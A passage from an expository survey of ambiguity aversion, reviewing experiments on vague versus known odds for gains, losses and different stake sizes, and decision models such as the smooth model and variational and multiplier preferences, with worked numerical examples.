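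Each student bet on both colours, and so could choose the known urn 0, 1 or 2 times. The average was 1.49 for gains and 1.20 for losses, a statistically significant difference. Twenty-eight students chose the known urn both times for gains and 21 for losses, while 6 chose the unknown urn both times for gains and 12 for losses. If the same weights applied to both kinds of bet, the gain and loss figures should differ only by noise. But the change was more a weakening of aversion than a reversal, since even for losses more students chose the known urn twice than the unknown urn twice. Trautmann and Wakker could not reject the hypothesis that the students were neutral about vague losses.

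### A larger test with gains, losses and both together

*Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) provides the most systematic comparison of gains and losses. Its 501 participants each received 20 euros and faced only one of seven kinds of bet, so nobody could contrast gains with losses. Each participant picked a colour before reading any instructions, and that colour later determined their vague bet, so the experimenters could not have rigged the opaque bag against them. The bag held 100 chips, in up to two colours for a best-guess probability of 0.5 or up to ten colours for a best-guess probability of 0.1.

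Participants first chose between the vague bet and a precise one with the same best guess. They then compared the vague bet with nine precise bets, whose known chances ranged from 0.25 to 0.65 in the two-colour case and from 0.01 to 0.25 in the ten-colour case. These comparisons gave a matching probability. The table shows the results for everyone and, in the last two columns, for participants who were not close to neutral. Best guesses and matching probabilities refer to the outcome named first in each row.

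| Bet, in euros | Best guess | Took the vague bet | Median matching probability | Close to neutral | Took the vague bet, others | Median, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 20, else 0 | 0.5 | 39% | 0.48 | 63% | 15% | 0.43 |
| Lose 20, else 0 | 0.5 | 48% | 0.53 | 78% | 65% | 0.43 |
| Win 20, else 0 | 0.1 | 58% | 0.12 | 70% | 71% | 0.15 |
| Lose 20, else 0 | 0.1 | 63% | 0.09 | 67% | 28% | 0.15 |
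| Lose 10, else win 10 | 0.5 | 34% | 0.53 | 82% | 38% | 0.43 |
| Lose 10, else win 10 | 0.1 | 58% | 0.12 | 67% | 57% | 0.15 |
| Win 10, else lose 10 | 0.1 | 67% | 0.12 | 81% | 85% | 0.15 |

For fifty-fifty gains, people showed the usual ambiguity aversion, but it was mild: they were willing to give up about two percentage points of winning chance to avoid the vague bag. For fifty-fifty losses, the participants as a group were indistinguishable from neutral. They leaned towards the vague bag for both a one-in-ten gain and a one-in-ten loss, but the preference was significant only in the matching probabilities for the gain and only in the direct choice for the loss. Over the four bets with only gains or only losses, Kocher and colleagues found no overall tendency to avoid vagueness.

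The fourfold pattern appears only among participants who were not close to neutral. They avoided vagueness for fifty-fifty gains and one-in-ten losses, and sought it for fifty-fifty losses and one-in-ten gains. Fixed weights cannot produce the reversal between fifty-fifty gains and losses. They imply that the medians for winning and losing should add up to 1, but in this group both were 0.43, which adds up to 0.86. For all participants, the medians were 0.48 and 0.53, which add up to 1.01. So most of the evidence against fixed weights here comes from a minority made up of 26 people who faced the fifty-fifty gain and 16 or 17 who faced the fifty-fifty loss.

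The label "close to neutral" can also include people with a real preference for vagueness. In the two-colour bets it covers anyone whose matching probability was within five percentage points of 50%, and in the ten-colour bets anyone within three points of 10%. Three points is a wide margin when the best guess is only 10%. Someone who prefers the vague bag to a known 10% chance of losing, but not to a known 7% chance, would still be labelled close to neutral.

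Of the 73 people who bet on an unlikely loss, 46 took the vague bag in the direct choice. Only seven of the 25 who were clearly not neutral did so, so 39 of the 48 near-neutral participants, or about 80%, must have taken it. In the other three groups with only gains or only losses, the near-neutral participants split roughly evenly, as expected if they were indifferent. Most people in this experiment seem to have had a slight liking for vague odds on an unlikely loss, while a third, the group that the fourfold pattern describes, had a stronger dislike of them.

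Kocher and colleagues tested whether a taste for vague losses is part of the same tendency that often leads people to gamble to escape a sure loss. They asked participants for their certainty equivalents of bets with known probabilities. Participants took risks with fifty-fifty losses and were cautious with fifty-fifty gains, as in many other experiments, but there was no significant correlation between a person's attitude to risk and their attitude to vagueness.

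### Investments judged against a target

Managers usually have a target, and a return below it can feel like a loss even when the investment makes money. *Effects of Outcome and Probabilistic Ambiguity on Managerial Choices* (Ho, Keller and Keltyka, 2002) used this idea in two experiments with MBA students. *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (Sozzo, 2019) gives the figures for the choices with vague probabilities.

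| Measure and target | Outcome | Known chance | Vague chance | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on investment, 16% | below target | 60% | 40–80% | vague, 59% |
| Return on investment, 16% | above target | 63% | 42–84% | precise, 66% |
| Internal rate of return, 15% | below target | 65% | 45–85% | vague, 65% |
| Internal rate of return, 15% | above target | 68% | 47–89% | precise, 62% |

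Each known chance is the midpoint of the matching range. A Hurwicz bettor who took these ranges at face value would need an a below one half to prefer the vague option for losses and above one half to prefer the precise option for gains. Fixed Choquet weights are harder to rule out. Under those weights, a bettor who prefers the vague option when the chance of missing the target is 60% must also prefer it when the chance of reaching the target is 40%. The same weights can favour the vague option at 40% and the precise one at 63%, if the preference switches somewhere between them.

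The majorities are also modest. Sozzo gives the number of students as 40, which would make 59% about 24 students against 16, a split that chance could easily produce. Ho and colleagues, who give the number as 79, described their own result more cautiously. With vague probabilities, they found the switch only when the students saw little difference in riskiness between the two options in the loss condition. The switch was more dependable when the size of the return was vague and the students did not have to weigh probabilities. Most then chose the vague return when it fell short of the target and the definite one when it exceeded the target.

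Sozzo attributes the switch to hope and fear, terms he uses in discussing an earlier study of managers by Viscusi and Chesson. If a doctor says you probably have a serious disease, and some other doctors think it more likely and others less likely, their disagreement gives you some hope. If the first doctor thinks the disease unlikely, the same disagreement is frightening. This explains why attitudes to a loss should depend on how likely the loss is, but it is less helpful at fifty-fifty, where there is as much reason for hope as for fear.

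### Giving losses weights of their own

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's prospect theory, in the 1992 version that covers unknown odds, has two sets of event weights, W⁺ for gains and W⁻ for losses. People judge outcomes by their distance from a reference point, usually what they have now, whose utility is zero. A bet that wins x if E happens and otherwise loses y is worth

W⁺(E) × u(x) + W⁻(not E) × u(−y).

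A bet that can only win x on E is worth W⁺(E) × u(x), and a bet that can only lose y on E is worth W⁻(E) × u(−y). The two sets of weights are independent. A person can therefore treat a vague fifty-fifty chance of a prize as a 0.45 chance of winning and a vague fifty-fifty chance of a loss as a 0.45 chance of losing, and so prefer precise odds for the prize and vague odds for the loss.

A Hurwicz bettor can do the same by using one value of a for gains and another for losses. With the urn of 25 to 75 balls, an a of 0.7 for gains and 0.3 for losses gives both the prize and the loss a weight of 0.40. Trautmann and Wakker worked out what has to change in Choquet expected utility. Mixing a third bet into each of two others now has to preserve the preference between them only if all three bets rank the possible events in the same order and agree about which events bring gains and which bring losses.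 For bets with only gains, or only losses, the theory is unchanged.

Separate weights for gains and losses do not by themselves make attitudes depend on likelihood. That dependence requires insensitivity, a tendency to treat middling probabilities as more alike than they are. An insensitive person responds strongly to the difference between impossible and unlikely, or between likely and certain, and weakly to the differences in between. Suppose someone's matching probability for winning is 0.05 + 0.8p, for best guesses p from 0.1 to 0.9. Raising the best guess by ten percentage points then raises the matching probability by only eight. The table extends this example to losses in two ways, either with one set of weights for both gains and losses or with separate weights for losses that happen to follow the same formula.

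| Best guess | Winning | Losing, one set of weights | Losing, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13, vague | 0.23, precise | 0.13, precise |
| 0.5 | 0.45, precise | 0.55, precise | 0.45, vague |
| 0.9 | 0.77, precise | 0.87, vague | 0.77, vague |

The word after each figure names the bet the person takes. The choices in the two loss columns differ only at even odds. Insensitivity alone is enough to produce the fourfold pattern at low and high probabilities.

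Bets that can either win or lose are a harder test because they involve the weights for both gains and losses. Losses usually count for more than gains, and Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Source-Dependence of Utility and Loss Aversion*, report that most studies find a ratio of about two to one. If winning 10 euros has a utility of 1 and losing 10 euros has a utility of −2, a bet at known even odds is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If vagueness lowers both weights to 0.45, as in the last column of the table, the vague bet is worth 0.45 − 0.9 = −0.45, and the person should prefer it to the bet with known odds.

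Only 34% of the participants in Kocher and colleagues' experiment took the vague bet. If we instead use the median weights for their whole sample, 0.48 for winning and 0.53 for losing, the vague bet is worth about −0.58 and most people should avoid it, as they did. The evidence from bets at long odds is mixed. When a gain was unlikely and a loss likely, participants clearly preferred the vague bag, as the fourfold pattern predicts. When a loss was unlikely and a gain likely, the pattern predicts ambiguity aversion for both the gain and the loss. The matching probabilities showed aversion, but 58% of participants took the vague bag in the direct choice.

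Another approach leaves the event weights unchanged and puts the asymmetry between gains and losses into utility. In the smooth model, a person works out the expected utility of a bet under each probability assignment, applies a second curve to the results, and then averages them. If this curve bends one way above zero and the other way below it, it can produce different attitudes for gains and losses. Trautmann and Wakker note that a kink at zero can make losses weigh more heavily under vague odds than under known ones.

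Abdellaoui and colleagues measured the utility of gains and losses for 75 economics students, once with an urn of five red and five black balls and once with an urn of ten balls in unknown proportion. They found no difference in the shape of utility between the two urns, and losses weighed more heavily than gains by about the same amount in both. This supports models that place the dislike of vagueness in event weights rather than in utility, though a study of 75 students could have missed a small difference.

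### What counts as a loss

Few people will come to a laboratory to lose their own money, so experiments on losses either use imaginary sums or hand out money first. Abdellaoui and colleagues used imaginary sums and paid a flat fee of 10 euros, because they wanted amounts large enough to reveal the shape of utility, including a gain of 2,000 euros. Kocher and colleagues gave their subjects 20 euros first. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu needed large incentives to make people think seriously about rare events, so they either gave their subjects 300 euros that they could lose or let them win the same amount.

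Giving participants money to bet with can blur the line between gains and losses. Some participants who are given 20 euros and lose it if red comes up may see the bet as a possible loss. Others may see it as a chance to earn 20 euros if red doesn't come up, which is a gain. Kocher and colleagues point out that this second view would hide any difference between gains and losses in their data. It could do so at even odds, because participants would treat the loss as an ordinary fifty-fifty gain and show the usual ambiguity aversion. Some of the apparent neutrality towards fifty-fifty losses may therefore come from averaging over people who saw the bet differently.

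The same explanation fails for unlikely losses. A 10% chance of losing the 20 euros is also a 90% chance of keeping them, and the fourfold pattern predicts aversion to vague probabilities for both unlikely losses and likely gains. Most participants should therefore have taken the precise bag whether they saw the bet as a possible loss or a possible gain, but 63% took the vague one.

Results on losses vary more than results on fifty-fifty gains. Among earlier experiments that included losses, Lahno (2014), in *Social anchor effects in decision-making under ambiguity*, listed seven that reported ambiguity seeking, eight that reported neutrality and six that reported a fourfold pattern. Differences in the odds, the payment and how participants were asked could account for much of this variation.

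In Lahno's own experiment, participants gave matching probabilities for a two-colour bet, either for gains or for losses, and later repeated the task, some after seeing another participant's earlier answers. About 90% were on the same side of neutrality both times, but the strength of their preference changed in half of all cases. For losses, people who had sought vagueness were more likely to change their answers than people who had avoided it, and the changes tended towards neutrality even when they had seen nobody else's choices. A preference for vagueness in losses may be partly a first reaction that weakens when people face the same bet again.

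## What happened in experiments when the sums were raised

An experimenter has to offer both vague and precise bets at both small and large sums to test whether people who take the vague bet for a small sum prefer the precise one for a large sum. Most experiments on vagueness use a single sum. The few that raised it did so by anything from a fifth to a hundredfold, and their results depend heavily on the chance of winning.

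### Larger sums and known odds

Offering both precise and vague bets matters because larger sums also change how people value known odds. Charles Holt and Susan Laury multiplied prizes of about $2 by twenty and found that people became more cautious. Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2010), in *Incentive Effects on Risk Attitude in Small Probability Prospects*, offered some groups prizes of about 4 euros and others prizes four or ten times as large. People typically value a small chance of winning above its average payoff, but the groups offered larger prizes did so less.

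In *Rationality on the rise* (2010), Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues traced the growing caution about gains mainly to event weights, rather than to the more obvious cause, a utility function that flattens as sums grow. Most of their subjects gave the same known chance less weight when the prize was larger. For losses, they found no coherent change. A 2013 working paper from Berlin, *Separating attitudes towards money from attitudes towards probabilities*, also attributes the effect of higher stakes to the weights and not to utility.

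The effect appears at modest sums. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) asked 24 Columbia students to bid for bets on five sums between $5.55 and $22.20, repeating each bet eight times. For both gains and losses, bids fell as a share of the bet's average payoff when the sum rose, and they fell most when the chance of the gain or loss was small. People therefore offered proportionally less to escape a larger possible loss, which is hard to describe as growing caution.

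Higher stakes can make people more cautious even when the chances are known, so an experimenter has to separate this effect from a dislike of vagueness. Suppose someone values a known 7/8 chance of winning 120 Birr, the Ethiopian currency, at 96 Birr (0.80 of the prize), and a vague bet with the same best guess at 84 Birr (0.70). When the prize doubles, the person values the known bet at 180 Birr (0.75) and the vague one at 144 Birr (0.60). The vague bet's value has fallen by 0.10 of the prize, but half of that fall is ordinary caution, which lowers the known bet's value too. Only the other 0.05, which widens the gap between the bets from 0.10 to 0.15, can reflect a stronger dislike of vagueness.

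### Doubling the sums in Addis Ababa

Bouchouicha, Martinsson and colleagues (2017), in *Stake effects on ambiguity attitudes for gains and losses*, measured this gap at two levels of stakes. They recruited 157 students at Addis Ababa University and excluded 12 who had misunderstood the task or left questions blank. Of the rest, 83 faced a baseline prize of 120 Birr and 62 faced one of 240 Birr. The smaller prize had the purchasing power of about 20 euros, or 20 to 25% of the median participant's monthly spending. Each participant saw only one level, so a contrast between the two could not affect their answers.

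The known odds came from a transparent urn with eight balls numbered 1 to 8. The opaque urn also held eight numbered balls, but some numbers could be missing and others could appear more than once. The students had no reason to think any number more common than another, so the best guess at each chance was the same for both urns. The chances were 1/8, 2/8, 3/8, 5/8, 6/8 and 7/8. Students chose between each bet and a list of sure amounts that rose in steps of 3 Birr, and the point where a student switched gave the certainty equivalent. For losses, the students risked money that the experimenters had given them. At the end, the experimenters drew one decision at random and paid it out.

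For each student, Bouchouicha and colleagues fitted a straight line

certainty equivalent / x = c + s × (average payoff / x),

where x is the largest sum in the bet. Someone who valued every bet at its average payoff would have c = 0 and s = 1. With c = 0.15 and s = 0.6, a student values a 1/8 chance of 120 Birr at 27 Birr, above its average of 15, and a 7/8 chance at 81 Birr, below its average of 105. The left end of the line, at a chance of zero, describes the student's attitude to unlikely outcomes, and the right end, at a chance of one, the attitude to likely ones. Each student had one line for known odds and another for unknown odds. The difference between them is the student's attitude to vagueness.

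The table shows how the 240 Birr group differed from the 120 Birr group. All values are relative to the size of the sum.

| Outcome | Known odds | Unknown odds | Attitude to vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely gain | less risk seeking (p = 0.006) | no clear change (p = 0.27) | more seeking, marginal (p = 0.083) |
| Likely gain | more averse, marginal (p = 0.073) | more averse (p < 0.001) | more averse (p = 0.002) |
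| Unlikely loss | no clear change (p = 0.39) | more averse (p = 0.011) | more averse (p = 0.006) |
| Likely loss | no clear change (p = 0.27) | no clear change (p = 0.32) | more seeking (p = 0.028) |

Doubling the sums strengthened the fourfold pattern, but in different ways for unlikely and likely gains. For unlikely gains, the students with more at stake valued bets with precise probabilities less. This made vague bets look better by comparison, although the students did not value those more highly. For likely gains, they valued both kinds of bet less, but the drop was larger for vague bets.

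Averaged over all chances, attitudes to vagueness did not change significantly for gains (p = 0.31) or for losses (p = 0.25). Bouchouicha and colleagues calculated this average as 1 − s − 2c, which is exactly twice the distance by which the line falls below 0.5 at even odds. They therefore also found no detectable change for a fifty-fifty bet, the case Ellsberg made famous and the one closest to the running example. No student bet at even odds, so the result for that bet comes from the line between the bets at 3/8 and 5/8.

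The results count against the rules with fixed event weights, whatever the shape of the utility function. Under those rules, matching probabilities do not change with the sum, so a larger sum must affect the value of vague bets in the same way as the value of known bets. For losses, doubling the sum left the line for known odds about where it was, yet the students became more averse to vague odds on unlikely losses. For gains, the line for known odds moved down by about the same distance along its whole length, so the line for unknown odds should have done the same. Instead, it dropped at the likely end and barely moved at the unlikely end.

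The answers were noisy. Another 32 students had a line that sloped downwards, which means that they tended to value a better chance of a prize less than a worse one, or minded a likely loss less than an unlikely one. Bouchouicha and colleagues left them out, which reduced the groups to 64 and 49, though including them gave qualitatively the same results. The last column of the table also reports four tests, and a standard correction for running that many would require a p-value below 0.0125. Only the increases in aversion, for likely gains and unlikely losses, pass it. The evidence for the shift towards vagueness for likely losses is particularly weak, since neither of the lines behind it moved significantly.

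The students in Addis Ababa also took more risks with known odds than people in Western samples usually do. Bouchouicha and colleagues expect their results to hold elsewhere because larger sums affected known-odds choices in the same direction as in China, India, France, Britain and the United States. That is reassuring about the method, but their new finding concerns unknown odds. *Off the Charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2017) studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found aversion to vague gains in every country and much weaker aversion to vague losses. The general attitudes are therefore not specific to Ethiopia, though the effect of doubling the sums might be.

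### Imagining other probabilities

*Venture Theory* (Hogarth and Einhorn, 1990) presents a psychological theory that would have predicted much of the pattern in the later Ethiopian experiment. It proposes that people start from a stated probability and adjust it by imagining other values it might have. They imagine more when the payoffs are larger and when the probability seems more ambiguous, and the amount also depends on how far the stated probability is from 0 and 1. The adjustment goes up or down depending on how much weight people give to the values above and below the starting point.

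In a simple version, a person imagines the probability p moving a fraction t of the way up to 1 and the same fraction of the way down to 0, and adds both movements to p. The resulting weight is

p + t(1 − p) − tp = p + t(1 − 2p).

Suppose t is 0.1 for a small sum and 0.2 for a large one. A probability of 0.9 then gets a weight of 0.82 at the small sum and 0.74 at the large one, because there is more room to imagine probabilities below 0.9 than above it. A probability of 0.1 gets weights of 0.18 and 0.26. At even odds the weight is 0.5 whatever the sum. Larger sums therefore make likely prizes less attractive, unlikely prizes more attractive, likely losses less frightening and unlikely losses more frightening. The last column of the Ethiopian table matches all four directions and shows no detectable change at even odds.

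The theory predicts choices less well when the odds are known. It implies that larger payoffs should prompt more imagining in this case too, although less than with vague odds, and so raise the weight of a known long shot. But the students in Addis Ababa valued known long shots less when the prize doubled. For losses with known odds, the size of the sum made no difference to these students or, as Bouchouicha and colleagues report, to Hogarth and Einhorn's own subjects.

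Vieider (2012), in *Moderate stake variations for risk and uncertainty, gains and losses*, found that raising or lowering sums by 20% changed only the utility function, but larger changes could also alter the event weights. This effect on weights was stronger for known odds than for unknown ones, whereas in Addis Ababa the line for unknown odds was the one that changed slope. In Vieider's experiment, the effect on weights was also larger for losses than for gains, but an opposite change in utility offset it. This may be why experiments that measure only the overall value of a bet so often find that the size of a loss doesn't matter.

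### A hundredfold increase in imaginary money

Inukai and Takahashi (2009), in *Decision under ambiguity*, raised the sums a hundredfold, but with imaginary money. They gave 122 university students Ellsberg's three-colour problem with gains and losses of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 yen, or roughly $10, $100 and $1,000. Blue and green balls replaced Ellsberg's black and yellow ones, so the bets with known odds were red, at 1/3, and "blue or green", at 2/3. The table gives the share who chose the known odds.

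| Sum in yen | Win, 1/3 | Win, 2/3 | Lose, 1/3 | Lose, 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 72% | 65% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 68% | 77% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 75% | 67% | 72% | 43% |

At a chance of 1/3, between 65% and 77% chose red in every condition, with no significant differences between the sums or between gains and losses. At a chance of 2/3, the shares also changed little with the sum, although most students preferred the vague odds for a loss. Just over half the students made Ellsberg's contradictory pair of choices for gains, 53% at 1,000 yen and 54% at 100,000. The small changes for gains went in the opposite direction to the Ethiopian pattern. As the sum rose, the known odds became slightly more popular for the less likely prize and slightly less popular for the more likely one.

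This result is weaker evidence for a fixed attitude than a hundredfold increase might suggest. The percentages and test statistics fit about 60 answers per condition, not 122, and with so few answers a real shift of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Simple choices also don't measure how strong a preference is. A student who slightly prefers red for 1,000 yen and strongly prefers it for 100,000 gives the same answer both times, so raising the sum can change the answers only of people close to indifference. Inukai and Takahashi suggested that an effect might appear if experimenters asked for certainty equivalents, as Bouchouicha and colleagues later did.

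Imaginary money may also matter. Khaw and colleagues note that Holt and Laury, using known odds, found that people grew more cautious with larger sums when the payoffs were real. People who answer hypothetical questions may not picture what losing or missing out on 100,000 yen would be like. But stake size can also affect choices when the money is imaginary. Harry Markowitz suggested in 1952 that people gamble on long shots for small gains but not for large ones, and John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker found this in 1980 without paying their subjects according to their choices. Bouchouicha and Vieider returned to Markowitz's idea in *Accommodating stake effects under prospect theory* (2017) and also found that risk preferences could change with the size of the outcomes. It is still unclear how imaginary sums affect attitudes to vagueness, because Inukai and Takahashi's experiment differs from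 the Ethiopian one in the odds and in how attitudes were measured, as well as in the money.

Yoram Halevy ran a version of Ellsberg's two-urn problem with ten-ball urns, then repeated it with prizes ten times as large. Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016), in *Ellsberg Paradox*, reanalyzed these data and found that 22.2% of subjects preferred the vague urn for the small prize and 25% for the large one. The difference is not significant, and only 38 people faced the larger prize, but the results give no sign that raising real prizes tenfold pushes people towards the precise urn at even odds.

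### Where larger sums favour the precise bet

In their own experiment, Kovářík and colleagues came closest to observing the switch directly, because over 700 students ranked precise and vague urns against each other for real money. Each student ranked four bets that paid either $50 or $100 for a win and $5 otherwise. The experimenters then picked one student in ten, drew two of the four bets at random and played the one the student had ranked higher.

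In one version, the precise urn held three winning chips out of four. The vague urn held one chip of a colour the student chose and one of unknown colour, so the chance of winning was either 1/2 or 1, with a midpoint of 3/4. For a $50 prize, 79.7% of students preferred the precise urn, and for a $100 prize, 88.6% did (p = 0.019). In the other version, the chance of winning was 5/8 in the precise urn and between 2/8 and 1 in the vague one. There, 80.7% preferred the precise urn for $50 and 81.4% for $100, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.82).

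Kovářík and colleagues interpret the difference between the versions as a sign that people dislike complicated bets as well as vague ones. The larger midpoint in the version with four chips is another possible reason, and it would fit the growing aversion to vague odds on likely gains in Addis Ababa. The result could also be due to chance. The students' rankings allow twelve comparisons between pairs of bets across the two versions, and the prize made a significant difference at the 5% level in only this one. If the comparisons were independent and the prize had no effect, at least one would still be significant almost half the time.

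For unlikely losses, supporting evidence comes from *Limiting Liability?*, Koch and Schunk's study of auditors' liability. Subjects faced small chances of losing real money. Some could lose no more than their show-up fee, while others could also lose their own money. The second group was more averse to both vague odds and known risk. This agrees with the Ethiopian result, but the groups differed in whose money they could lose as well as in how much, so the sum alone may not explain the difference.

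The evidence that people choose vague bets for small sums and precise bets for large ones is therefore strongest for likely gains, with chances of about 3/4 and above, and for unlikely losses. In Addis Ababa, larger sums instead made people more likely to choose the vague bet for unlikely gains and likely losses, but the evidence for this is weaker. At chances between 1/3 and 5/8, larger prizes had no detectable effect on the choice, and the running example, with chances of 0.5 and 0.55, lies in this range.

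Most people do not switch, even for likely gains. In Kovářík and colleagues' four-chip version, the large majority of students already preferred the precise urn when the prize was $50. About 20% preferred the vague urn for $50 and about 11% for $100, so the larger prize would have changed the choice of roughly one student in eleven.

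## Rules in which dislike of vagueness changes with the amount at stake

If a rule gives events fixed weights, the prize cancels out when two bets are compared. A rule in which choices change with the stake must therefore let something vary with the amount. Several rules that economists developed in the 2000s do this. A bettor who follows one of them can be almost indifferent to vagueness when 10 euros are at stake and strongly averse to it when 1,000 are, with the same information and tastes.

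The best known is the smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) set out in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. The bettor gives each probability that might be right a weight for how likely it is to be the right one. With an increasing function φ, the curve mentioned earlier in connection with losses, a bet f is worth

V(f) = the sum, over all probabilities π, of weight(π) × φ(expected utility of f under π).

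If φ is a straight line, the bettor ranks bets as if using the best guess. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as it rises, the bettor values a spread of possible expected utilities less than its average, and so is ambiguity averse. If φ is convex, so that it steepens as it rises, the bettor is ambiguity seeking.

A manager might hear a different estimate of a venture's chance of success from each of several experts. The weights represent how much the manager trusts each expert, and φ is concave if the manager is more cautious about bets on which expert is right than about bets with known odds. The model thus separates the manager's beliefs (the weights) from the manager's attitude to vagueness (φ). Under the maxmin rule, by contrast, a wider set of probabilities could reflect either vaguer information or a stronger dislike of vagueness.

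Bets on which expert is right are hard to observe, because nobody may ever find out. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) later derived the model from preferences over ordinary bets, with special attention to people who believe that enough data would reveal the true probabilities.

### The running example under the smooth model

Suppose the bettor thinks that the vague urn holds either 30 or 80 winning balls in 100 and that the two are equally likely, so the best guess is still 0.55. Let utility equal the amount in euros, and let φ be the square root. For a prize of x, the vague bet scores

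½√(0.3x) + ½√(0.8x) = 0.721√x,

and the precise bet scores √(0.5x) = 0.707√x. The factor √x is common to both, so the vague bet wins at every sum. The matching probability is always 0.52. This bettor dislikes vagueness, but by the same three percentage points at 10 euros as at 1,000.

Now let φ(y) = −exp(−0.01y), where y is in euros, and write t for 0.01 times the prize. The vague bet is better when

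½[exp(−0.3t) + exp(−0.8t)] < exp(−0.5t),

which simplifies to exp(0.2t) + exp(−0.3t) < 2. When t is small, the left side is about 2 − 0.1t, so the condition holds and the bettor takes the vague bet. As t grows, exp(0.2t) keeps rising while exp(−0.3t) can fall no further than zero. The two sides are equal when t is about 1.64, at a prize of about 164 euros. Above that, the bettor takes the precise bet.

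| Prize in euros | Matching probability of the vague bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.547 | vague |
| 100 | 0.519 | vague |
| 164 | 0.500 | indifferent |
| 1,000 | 0.369 | precise |
| 10,000 | 0.307 | precise |

The larger prize moves the possible expected utilities farther apart along φ, while the weights and φ itself stay the same. With 10 euros at stake, the two possible expected utilities are 3 and 8, and φ is almost straight between them. With 1,000 euros, they are 300 and 800, and φ curves sharply over that range.

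The last row is close to 0.3, the lowest probability of winning, so at high stakes this bettor behaves almost as the maxmin rule requires. This happens because exp(−0.8t) becomes negligible next to exp(−0.3t), and at 1,000 euros it is less than a hundredth as large. If we drop it, the vague bet is worth 0.3x + (ln 2)/0.01 to the bettor, or 0.3x plus about 69 euros. Under maxmin it is worth 0.3x. The extra 69 euros is 7% of a prize of 1,000 euros but less than 1% of a prize of 10,000.

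In an early version of their paper, Klibanoff and colleagues proved a related result, that for a fixed bet the smooth model's rankings approach those of the maxmin rule as aversion grows without limit. With an exponential φ, the two results are equivalent because only the product of the aversion coefficient and the prize matters. Multiplying the prize by 100 therefore has the same effect on the choice as multiplying the coefficient by 100.

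When the best guesses are equal, a bettor with a concave φ never prefers the vague bet. Suppose the vague urn is equally likely to hold 25 or 75 winning balls. If φ is concave, the average of φ(0.25x) and φ(0.75x) is never above φ(0.5x). A bettor who prefers the vague bet for 10 euros and the precise bet for 1,000 euros must therefore have a φ that is convex somewhere between 2.5 and 7.5 and concave somewhere between 250 and 750.

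The function φ(y) = y²/(y² + 10,000) is convex up to about 58 euros and concave above that. With this function, the bettor switches from the vague bet to the precise one at a prize of about 121 euros. Klibanoff and colleagues' axioms allow φ to be convex in some places and concave in others.

### Penalties on unlikely probabilities

The maxmin rule treats all the probabilities in the set as equally plausible, while variational preferences attach an index of plausibility to each, as *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) explains. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced variational preferences in 2006. A bet is worth

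the minimum, over all P, of (expected utility of f under P) + c(P).

The penalty c(P) is zero for the probabilities that the bettor finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. A pessimistic probability therefore affects the choice only if it lowers expected utility by more than its penalty.

Suppose that the best guess of 0.55 carries no penalty, that the lower probability of 0.3 carries a penalty of 20 euros, and that the penalty rises evenly in between. For a prize of x euros, the vague bet is then worth 0.55x or 0.3x + 20, whichever is smaller, and the precise bet is worth 0.5x. When the prize is 10 euros, the vague bet is worth 5.50 and the precise bet 5, so the bettor takes the vague bet. When the prize is 1,000 euros, the vague bet is worth 320 and the precise bet 500, so the bettor takes the precise bet. The lower probability determines the value of the vague bet above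 80 euros, and the bettor prefers the precise bet above 100. The choice changes because the penalty stays at 20 euros while the difference in value between the two probabilities grows with the prize.

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's multiplier preferences are the special case in which the penalty is a constant θ times the relative entropy between P and the best guess. Relative entropy measures how easily data would tell two probability assignments apart. For a bet that wins x with a best guess of 0.55, the minimum has an explicit formula:

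−θ × ln(0.45 + 0.55 × exp(−x/θ)).

If θ is 500 euros, the vague bet is worth 5.47 euros for a prize of 10 and 323 euros for a prize of 1,000, and the bettor switches to the precise bet at a prize of about 201 euros. At 1,000 euros, the probability that gives the minimum is about 0.14, although the urn is certain to hold at least 30 winning balls. The formula allows probabilities below 0.3 because it penalises every departure from the best guess in the same way and rules none out. Hansen and Sargent's penalty can instead apply to the bettor's weights on the two possible urns, with 30 and 80 winning balls. With θ at 100 euros, the result is exactly the smooth model with the exponential φ used above.

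Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, compared how people following these rules would hedge between a bet on an event and a bet against it. Someone who follows the maxmin rule hedges at all betting odds within their range of probabilities, whatever the prize. Someone who follows the smooth or variational rule hedges at fewer odds when the prize is small. As the prize grows, the odds at which they hedge fill more of the range, provided that aversion to vagueness does not fade as utility rises and that the penalty does not rise too steeply.

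Adding a penalty to expected utility can make dislike of vagueness change with the stake. In the confidence preferences of Alain Chateauneuf and José Heleno Faro, a bettor instead divides each expected utility by a measure of confidence in the probability behind it, then takes the lowest result. With full confidence in 0.55 and a confidence of 0.75 in 0.3, the vague bet is worth the smaller of 0.55x and 0.4x, which is always 0.4x, so the bettor takes the precise bet at every prize. Lowering the confidence in 0.3 to 0.5 makes the vague bet worth 0.55x at every prize. Dividing by confidence has the same proportional effect at every stake.

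With an exponential φ or an added penalty, larger sums strengthen the dislike of vagueness at every probability, for both gains and losses. This fits the clearer half of the Addis Ababa results, where aversion to vagueness grew with the stakes for likely gains and unlikely losses. It does not fit the weaker shift towards vague bets for unlikely gains and likely losses.

### Absolute and relative ambiguity aversion

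Economists use two ideas from the theory of risk to describe how attitudes to vagueness change with the stakes. Absolute ambiguity aversion concerns the effect of adding the same amount of utility to every outcome. It is constant if this never changes a person's choice between a vague bet and one with known odds, decreasing if it makes the person more tolerant of vagueness, and increasing if it makes them less tolerant. Relative ambiguity aversion concerns the effect of multiplying every utility by the same number, with the utility of the worst outcome set at zero, and is classified in the same way.

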